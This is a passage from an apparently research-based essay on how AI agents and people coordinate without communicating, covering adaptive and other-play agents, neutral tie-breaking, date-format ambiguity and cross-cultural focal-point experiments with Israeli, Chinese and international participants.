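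There is still little research on how people and AI systems adapt to each other. Of the 50 works that *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews, only seven study adaptation in both directions. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) tested adaptive agents in a cooking game in which two players who cannot talk have to settle on one of three recipes, and each must supply one of the ingredients. Several existing kinds of adaptive agent succeeded about 95% of the time with partners who never changed their approach, but between 35 and 56% of the time with partners who also adapted. The paper also cites a proof by Loftin and Oliehoek that no learning method can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner.

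### Which side should hold still

The formula above assumes both players switch with the same probability. If one switches with probability *s* and the other with probability *t*, they match with probability *s*(1 − *t*) + *t*(1 − *s*), which reaches 1 only when one always switches and the other never does.

In repeated games where players do best by taking different roles, identical players have to create the difference by chance. Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, showed that they can choose at random until their actions happen to differ, then follow a rule that turns this difference into roles. In a matching game, they can choose at random until they match, then repeat the choice that worked. With two options, this takes two attempts on average. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, analysed examples in which players use precedents as focal points in this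 way to reach and maintain coordination.

A person and an agent already differ, so they need not leave their roles to chance. Biswas and colleagues used training to divide the roles. They first trained partners against agents with fixed habits, and these partners learned to wait and see which recipe the other player was making. They then trained the main agent with these partners, and it learned to go first. It committed to a recipe before its partner in about 80% of episodes, and the partner followed in 84% of those episodes. The older agents went first in only 23 to 46% of episodes, and pairs often got stuck.

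The new agent succeeded 82% of the time with unfamiliar adaptive partners. In a test with 25 people, it succeeded in 79.6% of episodes, against 52.0% for the best of the older agents. Participants also rated it as more adaptive (4.42 against 2.56), although it had learned to lead. The study was small and compared it with one other agent, but the results support having the agent stick to its choice once it has made one.

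That seems to favour the fixed target, as does people's skill at adjusting to programmed partners in the card game described earlier. But all three recipes were equally good, and nothing in the study suggests that the participants already had a favourite. When a person does have a default, the agent can lead with the option that person probably prefers, then keep to it for the rest of the encounter so that the person can follow if the guess was wrong.

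Leading is riskier when the partner may be unable to follow. In a second version of the cooking game, where each partner could make only some of the recipes, the agent learned to pick up one ingredient, hold it, and watch how the partner reacted. When the partner couldn't use that ingredient, the agent changed recipe in 61% of cases. Only 21% of the episodes in which it changed succeeded, but none succeeded when it didn't.

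Fairness is another reason for the agent to do most of the adapting between encounters. An agent can easily keep a record of a thousand partners. A member of B who uses ten different systems built for A has to remember ten sets of habits, while a member of A has little to learn. Hawkins and colleagues note that differences in power, status or ability may determine who has to adapt more, but they leave the question to future work.

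An agent that leads can draw the wrong conclusions from its partners' choices, though. A member of B who has got used to following the agent will choose option 1, and the agent will count this as evidence that the person is from A. The pair will still match, but if the agent also uses these choices to revise its beliefs about B as a whole, it will wrongly expect the next member of B to prefer option 1. It should give more weight to choices that people made before they had seen it act.

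Both sides also have to know which of them will adapt, and at a first meeting the person may have no way to find out. If they can talk, one sentence is enough, such as "If we get cut off, I'll ring you back." Otherwise, the person has to guess whether machines of this sort lead or follow. Bhaskar notes that when players have no conflict of interest, many rules for assigning roles work equally well, so choosing among them is itself a coordination problem. A rule that seems obvious to one population may not seem obvious to another.

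## The case for leaving local cues out

Matching one population and adapting to each partner both require the agent to act on cues that mean something to a particular group. If its partner reads a cue differently, neither may notice until the harm is done.

Dates are a familiar example. Most countries write the day first, while the United States writes the month first, according to *How the ISO Date Format Tells Today*, a post by the American standards body ANSI. If an agent books a delivery for 03/04/2026, a British customer will expect it on 3 April and an American one on 4 March. Neither will notice a problem, because both dates exist. Someone who reads 25/04/2026 month first will soon notice, because there is no twenty-fifth month. The first twelve days of every month can be mistaken for another date, except when the day and month have the same number, as on 5 May. That leaves 132 ambiguous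 dates a year.

Local defaults can be worse than no defaults. In the example of populations A and B, mixed pairs match less often than two people who choose by tossing coins. Neutral tie-breaking avoids this by leaving out local cues.

### Standards and questions

People can sometimes replace a local cue with an explicit rule. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) did this for dates with ISO 8601, in which 3 April 2026 is 2026-04-03. The units run from largest to smallest, so, as ISO points out, sorting these dates as plain text also puts them in chronological order.

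The year-first date format is more familiar to some people than to others. IONOS's *ISO 8601*, a web-hosting company's guide, lists Japan, Korea, Hungary and Sweden among the countries that already use it. Other readers should have little trouble with it, because a four-digit number at the front can only be a year, and few people anywhere would then put the day before the month. The bigger limitation is that standards cover only problems somebody foresaw, and most matching games, such as who should ring back after a dropped call, have no standard.

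If the partner can answer, the agent can ask "Do you mean 3 April or 4 March?" without knowing anything about the partner's population. Asking can even work better than knowing the partner's group, because members of a group differ among themselves. With 70% of partners from A, an agent that always knew the group would match 77% of the time, and one that always played option 1 would match 65% of the time. If a match is worth 1 and an answer guarantees a match, asking is better than knowing the group as long as the question reduces the payoff by less than 0.23, and better than always playing option 1 as long as it reduces the payoff by less than 0.35.

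*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents would accept a lower reward for certainty of this kind. In the game Cat & Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to name the animal. The pair earns 10 if Bob is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without penalty, but the players have never agreed what the light means. She can also remove the wall, which lets Bob see the animal but reduces the pair's reward from 10 to 5. Either player can give up for a reward of 1 or less.

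Suppose Bob interprets the light as Alice intends with probability *p*. If he always guesses, the pair can expect:

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

This is more than 5 only if *p* is above 0.75. Without an agreed code, *p* is about one half and the average payoff from using the light is zero, so Alice should remove the wall.

Most of the models did not do this consistently, and pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on for a cat, reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 read the light as a warning that there was a dog, and each model treated its own reading as the usual one.

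When the models wrote programs to play the game, many relied on alphabetical order, which depends on the language even though it looks neutral. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). Hayler and colleagues then gave all the agents one written rule, to avoid any code or division of roles that they could swap for an equivalent one. With this rule, the agents consistently removed the wall and earned their 5.

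Asking takes time, though, and a person who has to answer a question before every trivial choice might prefer an agent that sometimes guesses wrong. In other cases, such as when two strangers are trying to find each other, asking is impossible.

### Other-play

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) considered designers who build agents separately and cannot confer, such as rival makers of driverless cars. They asked which training method the designers should all adopt so that their agents could work together when they first meet.

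Their answer, other-play, relies on the symmetries of a task, which are ways of relabelling it that leave it unchanged. Swapping the names "heads" and "tails" is a symmetry of the coin game, because neither side pays more. Write π₁ and π₂ for the two players' parts of a policy, and J(π₁, π₂) for the reward they can expect together. Self-play looks for the policy that maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises:

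the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ

Here φ(π₂) is the partner's part of the policy with its labels shuffled by φ. In the coin game, the policy "both say heads" earns 1 in self-play but 0.5 under other-play, because half of the shuffles turn the partner's heads into tails. In practice, each copy of the agent trains on its own randomly relabelled version of the task, so a code that depends on particular labels stops working.

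Hu and colleagues illustrate the result with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they earn one point. When the levers are all alike, the players can only choose at random, which earns 0.1 points on average. In a second version, one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1. The other nine are still interchangeable, so a pair that chooses among them at random earns about 0.11 on average. But both players can see which lever is different, and they earn 0.9 if they both pull it. That lever would still be the better choice if it were worth only 0.2.

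Agents that Hu and colleagues trained by self-play settled on one of the nine levers worth a full point. They earned that point with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other training runs. Agents trained by other-play chose the lever worth 0.9 and earned 0.9 with both kinds of partner.

Other-play is for players who cannot count on a shared prior context, so it deliberately ignores the information that Schelling's respondents used. Hu and colleagues argue that focal points such as the New York meeting place typically depend on labels that mean something because the players share such a context.

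"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination also tests other-play in the card game Hanabi, by shuffling the colours of the cards during training. The maximum score is 25. Agents trained with one self-play method averaged 24.0 with their own training partners but only 2.5 with agents from other training runs. Adding other-play raised the average with agents from other runs to 15.3, and adding it to a stronger version of the self-play method raised that average from 17.7 to 22.1. Twenty people from a board game club then each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, averaging 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

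That test compared other-play with an agent that had developed its own private code, which is a weak comparison. Hu and colleagues accept that if designers could accurately predict what people will do, the agent should play the best response to those predictions. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports on Hanabi agents trained partly on people's games from one website, BoardGameArena. They did better with strangers than human experts did, but they tended to do best with non-experts, and experts did clearly better than the agents when playing with other experts. The paper suggests that this may be because the website has few experts. An agent built on human data can therefore still suit some strangers better than others.

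Other-play also removes only the symmetries that its designers know about. One of the Hanabi agents learned to use a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours does not disrupt that code. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found a similar problem in a cooking game. Their other-play agents scored 117 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 47 in an earlier study. The researchers attribute the gain to changing how the agents saw the kitchen, which stopped them from building conventions on fixed positions. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) has agents discover symmetries for themselves, and reports that they then coordinate well with separately trained agents.

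### What a coin flip guarantees

In the example of populations A and B, both options give the same reward, so nothing in the task favours either. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) uses other-play in a two-way guessing task for this reason, to stop agents from preferring one guess unless their own observations support it. An agent with no such observations would choose each guess with equal probability.

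Suppose the agent plays option 1 with probability *x*, whoever the partner is. Its match rates are:

with A: 0.8*x* + 0.2(1 − *x*) = 0.2 + 0.6*x*

with B: 0.3*x* + 0.7(1 − *x*) = 0.7 − 0.4*x*

If group A usually chooses option 1 and group B usually chooses option 2, the agent's match rate with A rises with *x*, the probability that it plays option 1, and its match rate with B falls. Both rates are 0.5 at *x* = 0.5. With *x* above 0.5, the agent matches B less than half the time, and with *x* below 0.5, it matches A less than half the time. So among policies that treat all partners alike, an even coin flip gives the worse-served group its highest possible match rate. The agent doesn't need to know how often each group chooses option 1, because a fair coin matches any partner's choice half the time.

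In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) apply a similar principle by training agents for the mix of partners that is hardest for them, rather than a mix assumed to be likely. Their agents were more robust than agents trained by self-play and two other common methods, including in cooperative cooking tasks.

The guarantee has a drawback, as a comparison with the earlier policies shows. The last column is again for the case where 70% of partners come from A.

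| Policy | Match rate with A | Match rate with B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always play option 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Guess the group, right 75% of the time | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Spot half of B, mislabel 5% of A | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Always know the group | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

With the coin, B gains 20 points and A loses 30 compared with always playing option 1. Whether that is fair depends on how much worse a designer thinks it is to fail most of one group than to fail half of everybody.

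The table shows a more serious problem with tossing a coin. An agent that guesses the group correctly 75% of the time does better than the coin with both A and B, as does any agent that identifies more than half of each group correctly. Even the cautious agent in the fourth row, which identifies only half of B's members, does as well as the coin with B and far better with A. The case for tossing a coin is therefore strongest when the agent has no evidence about its partner, or when the evidence may be misleading.

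Choosing at random also works less well when there are more options. With five, a random choice matches only 20% of the time. If the designers know that 80% of A choose the first option and 70% of B choose the second, an agent that tosses a coin between those two will match at least 40% of A and 35% of B. But this requires knowing the local defaults that a strictly neutral agent ignores.

### When nothing stands out

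If a task has no distinctive option, other-play does no better than chance. Benintendi and colleagues showed this with a game in which two agents had to pick the same card out of five. Other-play prevented the agents from learning a rule such as "always pick green" but gave them no other way to coordinate.

To solve this, Benintendi and colleagues gave the agents a signal during the encounter itself. Each agent could see which parts of the scene its partner was attending to, roughly as people might follow each other's gaze until they settled on the same card. The researchers trained the agents to focus on the cards and to anticipate where the partner would look next. After seven steps, agents that had never met chose the same card 82% of the time. When they removed the view of the partner's attention, the focus on the cards or the shuffling of labels, the match rate fell to chance. They tested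 the method only with AI partners, which could read each other's attention directly, so whether it would work with a person is unknown. It also needs time and a view of the partner, which two people lost in a city don't have.

Other-play can fail even when one option is distinctive. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) proves that other-play may have several optimal policies that are incompatible with one another. Suppose two agents are rewarded only if they pull the same lever, and two levers give a reward of 1 while a third gives 0.5. The agents get 0.5 if both pull the third lever, and they also average 0.5 if each chooses at random between the other two. Both policies are optimal under other-play, but an agent following one never matches a partner following the other. The paper shows that an extra tie-breaking rule solves the problem in theory, but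 presents this as a drawback because other-play was supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaks.

A neutral agent may also fail to use cues that its partner does share. An agent matched with one of Schelling's respondents would do much worse by tossing a coin than by always saying heads. Researchers have measured a similar loss for agents that ignore people's preference for one side. A car, for example, clearly should not choose its side of the road at random. Hayler and colleagues found that agents following their rule against arbitrary codes kept choosing the safe option even in games where the players could have built up a convention during play. They still prefer this to relying on an arbitrary convention that may fail badly.

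### Whether standing out is itself cultural

Neutral tie-breaking relies on people everywhere noticing the odd one out and choosing it, but attitudes to oddness may differ between cultures. In *Deviance or uniqueness, harmony or conformity*, Kim and Markus (1999) argued that Americans associate uniqueness with freedom, while East Asians associate conformity with harmony. In one of their studies, 74% of European Americans chose a pen in an uncommon colour, compared with 24% of East Asians.

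The cultural difference may be smaller than the original study found. *Selecting the special or choosing the common* (2022) repeated that study in modified form with 729 people. The correlation between culture and choice was 0.12, compared with 0.52 in the original, partly because more Chinese participants chose the uncommon colour than before.

People choosing a pen for themselves have no partner to match. Someone who would never take the odd-coloured pen for themselves might still choose it in a matching game, because it is the only one that both players can single out. This argument doesn't work if the players have to name a colour instead of choosing a pen. With three blue pens and one orange one, "the common colour" and "the rare colour" each identify a single answer, so a cultural preference could decide between them.

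People may not look for a rule when they coordinate. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments. One strongly supported team reasoning, in which players ask what would work best for the pair. The other supported the theory that players try to predict each other's first instinct. An agent that always picks the odd one out suits team reasoners better, since a partner's first instinct may well be a familiar name.

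In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave language models questions from this research. Telling the models to consider general principles such as uniqueness and centrality barely increased how often they matched one another. Asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans improved matching markedly, to the human level or above. This favours local cues, but only for players who draw on the same culture, as these models probably did because they had learned much the same culture from their training data.

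Players can also disagree about which feature to follow when both can see the same ones. In a version of the lever game by Hayler and colleagues, one lever paid slightly more than the rest (1.01) and another had a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro's programs reliably chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the arrow in all six runs. To learn which cue people would follow, a designer has to test the populations the agent will meet. That takes some of the same data as matching those populations would, although the designer needs to find only one cue they all share.

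## Do people in different countries choose differently in matching games?

Populations A and B are invented, and real populations may never disagree as much. If people everywhere tended to pick the same options, designers could give all their agents one set of defaults without having to choose whose to use. But most experiments with matching games recruit students at one university, and only two studies seem to have given the same games to people in different countries and compared their answers.

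### Schelling's questions in 45 countries

Abitbol ran the earlier study, expecting a culturally mixed group to match less often than a uniform one. He emailed 556 members of the website of TED, which publishes recorded talks, inviting about 13 people from each of 45 countries and roughly as many men as women. In all, 199 people answered an online version of Schelling's questions, without payment. Americans were the largest national group, at 8% of respondents.

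Abitbol reworded the questions for an international audience, changing the New York question most. Participants had to imagine that they were travelling round the world, had agreed to meet a partner in a capital city, and had lost contact before settling which one. The table leaves out his questions about a grid of squares and a freely chosen number, which bear on reading direction and favourite numbers, the subjects of the next section.

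| Question | Answer | Schelling's respondents | Abitbol's participants | p-value between cultures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads or tails | Heads | 86% | 69% | 0.387 |
| Choose from 7, 100, 13, 261, 99 and 555 | 7, 100 or 13 | 90% | 67% | 0.713 |
| Where to meet | Grand Central (Schelling), London or Paris (Abitbol) | More than half | 54% | 0.466 |
| When to meet | Noon | Nearly all | 30% | 0.048 |
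| Name an amount of money | One million | 29% | 26% | 0.409 |
| Divide $100 into two piles | $50 in each | 88% | 83% | 0.250 |
| Where to meet on a map | The bridge | 88% | 25% | 0.678 |

The participants did much better than chance. An agent that always said heads would have matched 69% of this very mixed group, while an agent that tossed a coin would have matched 50%. Two participants picked at random would have matched each other 57% of the time, compared with 76% for two of Schelling's respondents. Some of the other rows make coordination look better than it was because they combine several answers. If the 54% who chose London or Paris split evenly between the two, a pair would meet in one of those cities only about 15% of the time.

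To test whether culture affected the answers, Abitbol asked participants to place themselves in one of ten cultural groups, such as Latin American, East Asian or English-speaking. For each question, he used a chi-square test to compare how often each group gave the popular answer with how often it would have done so if all the groups were alike. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if culture made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

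Abitbol writes that none of his nine tests reached significance, but the one for meeting time did, with a p-value of 0.048. He gives his threshold as 0.05%, presumably a slip for 0.05, and he doesn't say which groups favoured noon. The result is weak evidence of a cultural difference, because if culture had no effect, at least one of nine independent tests would fall below 0.05 about 37% of the time.

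The tests could easily have missed moderate differences. Only about eight participants placed themselves in the African group and about ten in the North European one. Abitbol reports four degrees of freedom for each test, which suggests that he merged the ten groups into five, with an average of 40 people. In a group of 40, the observed share choosing heads can differ from the true share by as much as 14 points by chance. The sample also includes only four or five people from each country, which is far too few to compare countries.

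Even so, if the five groups were about equal in size, the chi-square value for the coin question (4.1) means that no two of them differed by more than 21 percentage points in their share of heads, and that heads was the most common choice in all five. Two groups that differed by 50 points, as A and B do, would have produced a much larger value.

The same reasoning applies to the map, where the share choosing the bridge was 63 percentage points lower than in Schelling's sample. If some cultural groups had favoured the bridge and others a different landmark, that share would have varied between groups, but it was low in all of them and hardly varied. The way the survey was run may explain some of the gap because, as Abitbol points out, nobody could explain the questions to participants or check that they had understood the game. Schelling's samples were also small, with 42 people at most, and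 the two studies were half a century apart.

Abitbol concludes that he could not confirm his prediction that culturally mixed groups match less often. But a direct test would need a culturally uniform group answering the same survey, and he had none. He compared the cultural groups in his sample with one another, and informally compared the whole sample with Schelling's. The fall on the coin question, from 86% in Schelling's sample to 69% in Abitbol's, is larger than chance would usually produce, but too much else differed between the two studies to attribute it to the mixture of cultures.

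Abitbol concedes that his participants formed a like-minded community. They all spoke English, followed the same website, and had volunteered for an academic study, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The language of the survey may also have mattered. Everyone read the English phrase "heads or tails", and Zuckerman and colleagues found that heads loses most of its lead when the question puts tails first. The usual French phrase, *pile ou face*, puts tails first. Participants who answered in their own languages might have agreed less.

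### Telling people that their partner is foreign

Abitbol also tested whether people choose differently when they think their partner is foreign. He told some participants, chosen at random, that they were playing with someone "from another culture", and repeated this in every question. This group also answered questions about their own background before the game instead of after it. The rest were told only that a computer would pair them with an anonymous partner. Abitbol expected the first group to play differently and probably to match less often, as he explains in a later account of the same experiment, *Una aproximación experimental a la coordinación intercultural* (2013).

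The two groups' choices did not differ significantly. They were almost indistinguishable on the coin question (p = 0.938), the meeting time (p = 0.911) and the amount of money (p = 0.970). The map came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.062).

Abitbol's participants showed no sign of abandoning their own defaults to accommodate a partner from another culture. However, he didn't tell them which culture the partner came from, so they had no other group's default to switch to. People might still abandon their defaults for an artificial agent if they know it comes from an American company, because they could then try to match American defaults.

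In *An Experimental Study on the Relevance and Scope of Culture as a Focal Point*, Bogach and Leibbrandt had people from Japan, Korea and China play stag-hunt games and told some of them their partner's nationality. In these games, two players can cooperate for a large reward or each settle for a smaller, safer one. Players were more likely to try for the large reward when they knew only that their partner shared their nationality. The effect disappeared when they also learned other things about the partner. Players were no less likely to try for the large reward with a partner of a different nationality than with one of unknown nationality, which fits Abitbol's result. Telling players more about their partners generally made the two more likely to choose differently.

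In a stag-hunt game, unlike a matching game, one way of coordinating has a higher payoff than the other. The players know which outcome is best and have to decide whether to trust each other to aim for it. Shared nationality seems to have helped with that trust, but it may not help players choose between heads and tails.

### Israeli and Chinese students

In the other direct comparison, *Collectivism-individualism*, Mizrahi, Laufer and Zuckerman (2020) gave the same games to 93 students at Ariel University in Israel and 95 at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. They wrote that nobody had yet examined how culture affects the choice of focal points, apparently unaware of Abitbol's unpublished report.

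Each game showed a board with two squares and between one and seven circles. A player had to assign every circle to one of the squares, and scored a point if an unknown partner assigned all of them the same way. Each circle doubles the number of possible answers, so a board with five circles has 32. Students received credit towards their course grade for their points and learned their score only at the end. They played ten fixed boards, which Mehta, Starmer and Sugden had designed in 1994, and four random ones.

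Mehta and her colleagues had identified three rules that people seem to follow on such boards:

- Closeness assigns each circle to the nearer square.
- Accession treats circles at neighbouring points as one group and assigns the whole group to the nearer square.
- Equality gives each square the same number of circles, with those on the left going to the left-hand square.

All three rules lead to the same answer on some boards, but on others they conflict or none of them applies. The next table shows how often two students from the same university matched on each fixed board. *Modeling and predicting individual tacit coordination ability* (Mizrahi, Laufer and Zuckerman, 2022), a later paper on what appear to be the same Israeli students, is the source for how often players would match by chance and which rules apply.

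| Board | Chance | What the rules suggest | Israeli match rate | Chinese match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | All three agree | 0.710 | 0.786 |
| 2 | 0.06 | All three agree | 0.758 | 0.762 |
| 3 | 0.13 | Only accession applies | 0.361 | 0.414 |
| 4 | 0.06 | Only equality applies | 0.439 | 0.473 |
| 5 | 0.13 | Closeness and accession agree | 0.558 | 0.627 |
| 6 | 0.06 | Accession conflicts with equality | 0.526 | 0.418 |
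| 7 | 0.50 | No rule applies | 0.741 | 0.494 |
| 8 | 0.25 | No rule applies | 0.361 | 0.387 |
| 9 | 0.06 | Closeness and accession conflict with equality | 0.337 | 0.477 |
| 10 | 0.03 | Closeness conflicts with accession | 0.416 | 0.366 |
| Average | | | 0.5207 | 0.5204 |

On average, the Chinese and Israeli students matched almost equally often. Mizrahi and colleagues describe the Chinese students as better coordinators because they matched more often on seven of the ten boards, but the Israeli students' leads on the other three were large enough to offset those seven.

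The researchers report that nine of the ten gaps are statistically significant, but their test probably overstates the significance. It treats the students' match rates as independent observations, although each student's rate depends on what all the others chose. On a board with two possible answers, everyone who gave the same answer has the same match rate. A small change in how many students chose each answer therefore shifts nearly all the rates at once, which can make a trivial gap highly significant. By a rough calculation, chance alone would typically move most of the gaps by 5 to 9 points. Only the gap on board 7 is clearly larger than that, though the gap on board 9 may be too.

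#### Five strategies against three

Averages can hide differences between individuals, so the researchers also calculated how often each student followed each rule when it was available. A clustering program then sorted the students in each country by similar habits, producing three groups of Chinese students and five of Israelis.

Three groups appeared in both countries. The first, about 13% of the Israelis and 17% of the Chinese, seemed to choose without any rule and matched their fellow students less than a quarter of the time. The second, 28% of the Israelis and 47% of the Chinese, mostly followed closeness. The third, 37% of the Israelis and 36% of the Chinese, mostly followed equality. The two groups found only in Israel, together 23% of the students there, leaned towards closeness or equality but followed them less consistently.

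Mizrahi and colleagues connect this to the idea that China is a collectivist society, while Israel is more individualist and its members settle less readily on a few common strategies. They point out that British students in Mehta's study, from an even more individualist country, matched only 29% of the time on board 9, compared with 34% for the Israelis and 48% for the Chinese. But three student groups on one board are little evidence for a general theory, and on board 7 the Israelis matched far more often than the Chinese.

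The number of groups may also make the two countries look more different than they are. The extra Israeli groups used the same rules as everyone else, but less reliably. Students in both countries relied mainly on closeness and equality, and the countries differed mostly in how many students put each rule first.

Nationality added little to predictions based on a student's habits. The researchers' model used how often a student followed each rule to predict how often that student would match others from the same university. It explained 89.8% of the variation between students, and 90.3% when they let it weigh the rules differently for each country. They emphasize the average prediction error, which fell from 3.9 percentage points to 3.3, an improvement they give as 18.5%. They also selected the best of 1,000 runs of the model, which tends to make the result look better than it is.

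The model predicts how successful a student will be, but not which answer the student will choose, which is what an agent needs to know. The variation the model explains is also mostly within each country. Among the Israelis, the least successful student matched the others 2% of the time and the most successful 67%, according to the later paper.

#### Equal match rates, possibly different answers

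Mizrahi and colleagues matched every student only with others from the same university, and the students knew this. The experiment therefore did not measure how Israeli and Chinese students choose when matched with each other.

We also can't predict how mixed pairs would do from the match rates within each group, because two populations with opposite favourites can have the same match rate. We would need to know how many students in each group gave each answer, which the researchers reported only in part.

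For three boards, the published figures are enough to estimate how often an Israeli and a Chinese student would match. On board 2, where all three rules agree, 81 of the 93 Israelis gave the answer the rules suggest. The match rate implies that 83 of the 95 Chinese students also gave a single answer, almost certainly the same one. A mixed pair would therefore match about 76% of the time, as often as two students from the same country. On board 1, where the rules also agree, the estimate is about 74%, which is between the rates for Israeli pairs and Chinese pairs. Board 7 is the only one of the three where a mixed pair would match much less often than a pair from the same country.

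Board 9, which has four circles, could also be a problem. Equality assigns two circles to each square, while the other two rules assign one to the left square and three to the right. Among the Israelis, 47% followed equality and 33% the other two rules. The researchers don't give the Chinese figures, but more of the Chinese students were in the group that put closeness first. If most of them followed closeness here as well, the Israelis and the Chinese had different favourites, and an agent should give each a different answer. Anyone could check this in the researchers' published data.

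### What an agent gives up by staying neutral

Board 7 has one circle and two squares. Swapping left and right leaves the problem unchanged, so an agent trained by other-play would have to choose at random. The Israeli students nevertheless matched 74% of the time, and the Chinese students 49%.

The match rate reveals how many students chose each side. Suppose 79 of the 93 Israelis chose one square and 14 the other. A student from the first group has 78 others to match, and a student from the second has 13, so the match rate is:

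(79 × 78 + 14 × 13) / (93 × 92) = 6,344 / 8,556 = 0.741

Only this split produces exactly the reported rate, so about 85% of the Israelis made the same choice. The researchers suggest that they chose the square on the right, because earlier work found that Israelis tend to favour the right-hand position on symmetrical boards. For the Chinese students, only a split of 48 to 47 fits. Their rate is slightly below one half because no student is matched with themselves.

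An agent that knew which square the Israeli students preferred would match 85% of them by always choosing it. If it stayed neutral and tossed a coin, it would match 50%.

Whichever square the agent chooses, it matches about half of the Chinese students, no better than a coin flip. An agent that served both groups could therefore use the Israeli default for everyone and lose almost nothing. Adapting to each partner would not help, because the Chinese students have no default to adapt to.

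With a sample of 95 Chinese students, the true share of such students who would choose the Israelis' favourite square could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. At 40%, an agent that always chose that square would match 10 percentage points fewer of them than one that flipped a coin. A third population might also prefer the opposite square, in which case the agent would fail to match most of its members.

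Flipping a coin protects a designer who has no data from choosing the square that only 15% of the Israelis chose, and losing 35 points instead of gaining them. But a little data is enough in a population as lopsided as the Israeli students, where the majority in a sample of five would choose the more popular square 97% of the time.

An agent loses much less by staying neutral when people share a rule that settles the problem. On boards 1 and 2, an agent could follow closeness, accession or equality without knowing its partner's country and match 84 to 88% of students in both groups.

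### Comparisons that tested something else

Other experiments took place in more than one country without testing whether people there choose differently. Bardsley and colleagues ran one of their two experiments on focal points in Amsterdam and the other in Nottingham. The results supported different theories of how people coordinate, and they concluded that how people reason depends on the context of the decision. The two experiments used different games, for which Aharon and colleagues set out separate rules when they later gave both to language models. The results therefore can't show whether Dutch and English students reason differently.

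In *Tacit coordination and equilibrium selection*, Gunnthorsdottir and Thorsteinsson (2011) repeated in Iceland an experiment first run in another country, using a game in which players' contributions determine which group they join. Icelanders behaved much like the original players, both individually and as a group, which suggests that some kinds of unspoken coordination carry over well between countries. However, players in that game respond to the payoffs, whereas the payoffs in a matching game give no guidance, so local habits can have more influence.

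### How large the differences are

Across the ten boards, the Israeli and Chinese match rates differed by 8 percentage points on average, or 6 without board 7. Chance alone would produce differences of about that size in groups this small. The two groups' choices differed most on board 7, where about 85% of one group and half of the other picked the same square. In Abitbol's study, the share choosing heads varied by at most 21 points between cultural groups, assuming the groups were about equal in size.

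Neither study shows that the most common choice differed between populations, which is what would call for a different choice by the agent. Heads was probably the most common choice in all of Abitbol's cultural groups, and the Israeli and Chinese students are likely to have had different favourites only on board 9. These populations look more like the earlier populations A and C, which share a favourite but favour it to different degrees, than like A and B.

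This gives some support for using the same defaults in every country, at least for problems of this kind. An agent that chooses heads, divides $100 equally, and assigns each circle to the nearer square will often match people in many countries. Differences between countries would mainly affect how often it succeeds.

However, both studies probably understate how far populations differ. The participants were either students or well-educated English speakers who followed the same website, and such people are likely to be more alike across countries than their compatriots are. The problems also required little local knowledge. Abitbol removed the New York question because it would have made no sense to many of his participants, and assigning circles to squares requires no knowledge of Israel or China. A question about a common surname, a public holiday or the usual time for dinner would probably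 have divided the same people much more.

Neither study directly measured how much players lose when paired with someone from another country. The estimates for boards 1, 2 and 7 assume that students would make the same choices with a foreign partner as they did with their classmates. On board 7, a mixed pair would match half the time, so an Israeli student would lose 24 points by playing with a Chinese student instead of another Israeli, while the Chinese student would lose nothing. A better experiment would ask people in several countries the same questions, in their own languages, and pair some of them with partners from other countries. It would also need several hundred people in each country to detect gaps of 10 points reliably.

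## Reading direction and number preferences

Two of Schelling's puzzles may depend on habits that people pick up when they learn to read and count. In one, two players each write any positive number, and in the other, each ticks a square in a four-by-four grid. They win if they make the same choice. The squares differ only in position, so each player has to guess where on the page the other will start.

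In Schelling's sample, 24 of 41 people ticked the upper-left square, and all but three chose a square on the diagonal from that corner to the lower right. Zuckerman and colleagues gave the puzzle to 81 first-year students in Israel, who write from right to left. Forty ticked the upper-left square and 32 the upper-right one. In Abitbol's international survey, only 18% ticked the upper-left square, though about half chose a square on the diagonal from there to the lower right.

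| Sample | Upper left | Rest of that diagonal | Upper right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schelling's respondents (41) | 59% | 34% | 7% at most |
| Israeli students (81) | 49% | 11% at most | 40% |
| International survey (199) | 18% | 34% | Unreported |

The Israeli students chose the upper left nearly as often as Schelling's respondents did, and samples this small could easily produce the nine-point gap by chance. The groups differed clearly in what the remaining respondents chose. Most of Schelling's chose a square further down the diagonal, while most of the Israelis chose the upper right.

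An agent that always ticked the upper-left square would match 59% of Schelling's respondents and 49% of the Israeli students. If it switched to the upper right for Israelis, it would match only 40% of them. The two groups differ, but the upper left is the best single answer for both, so the agent gains nothing by finding out which group its partner belongs to. The difference does matter when people play each other. Two Israeli students would match about 40% of the time, while an Israeli paired with one of Schelling's respondents would match between 29% and 36% of the time, depending on who made the less popular choices.

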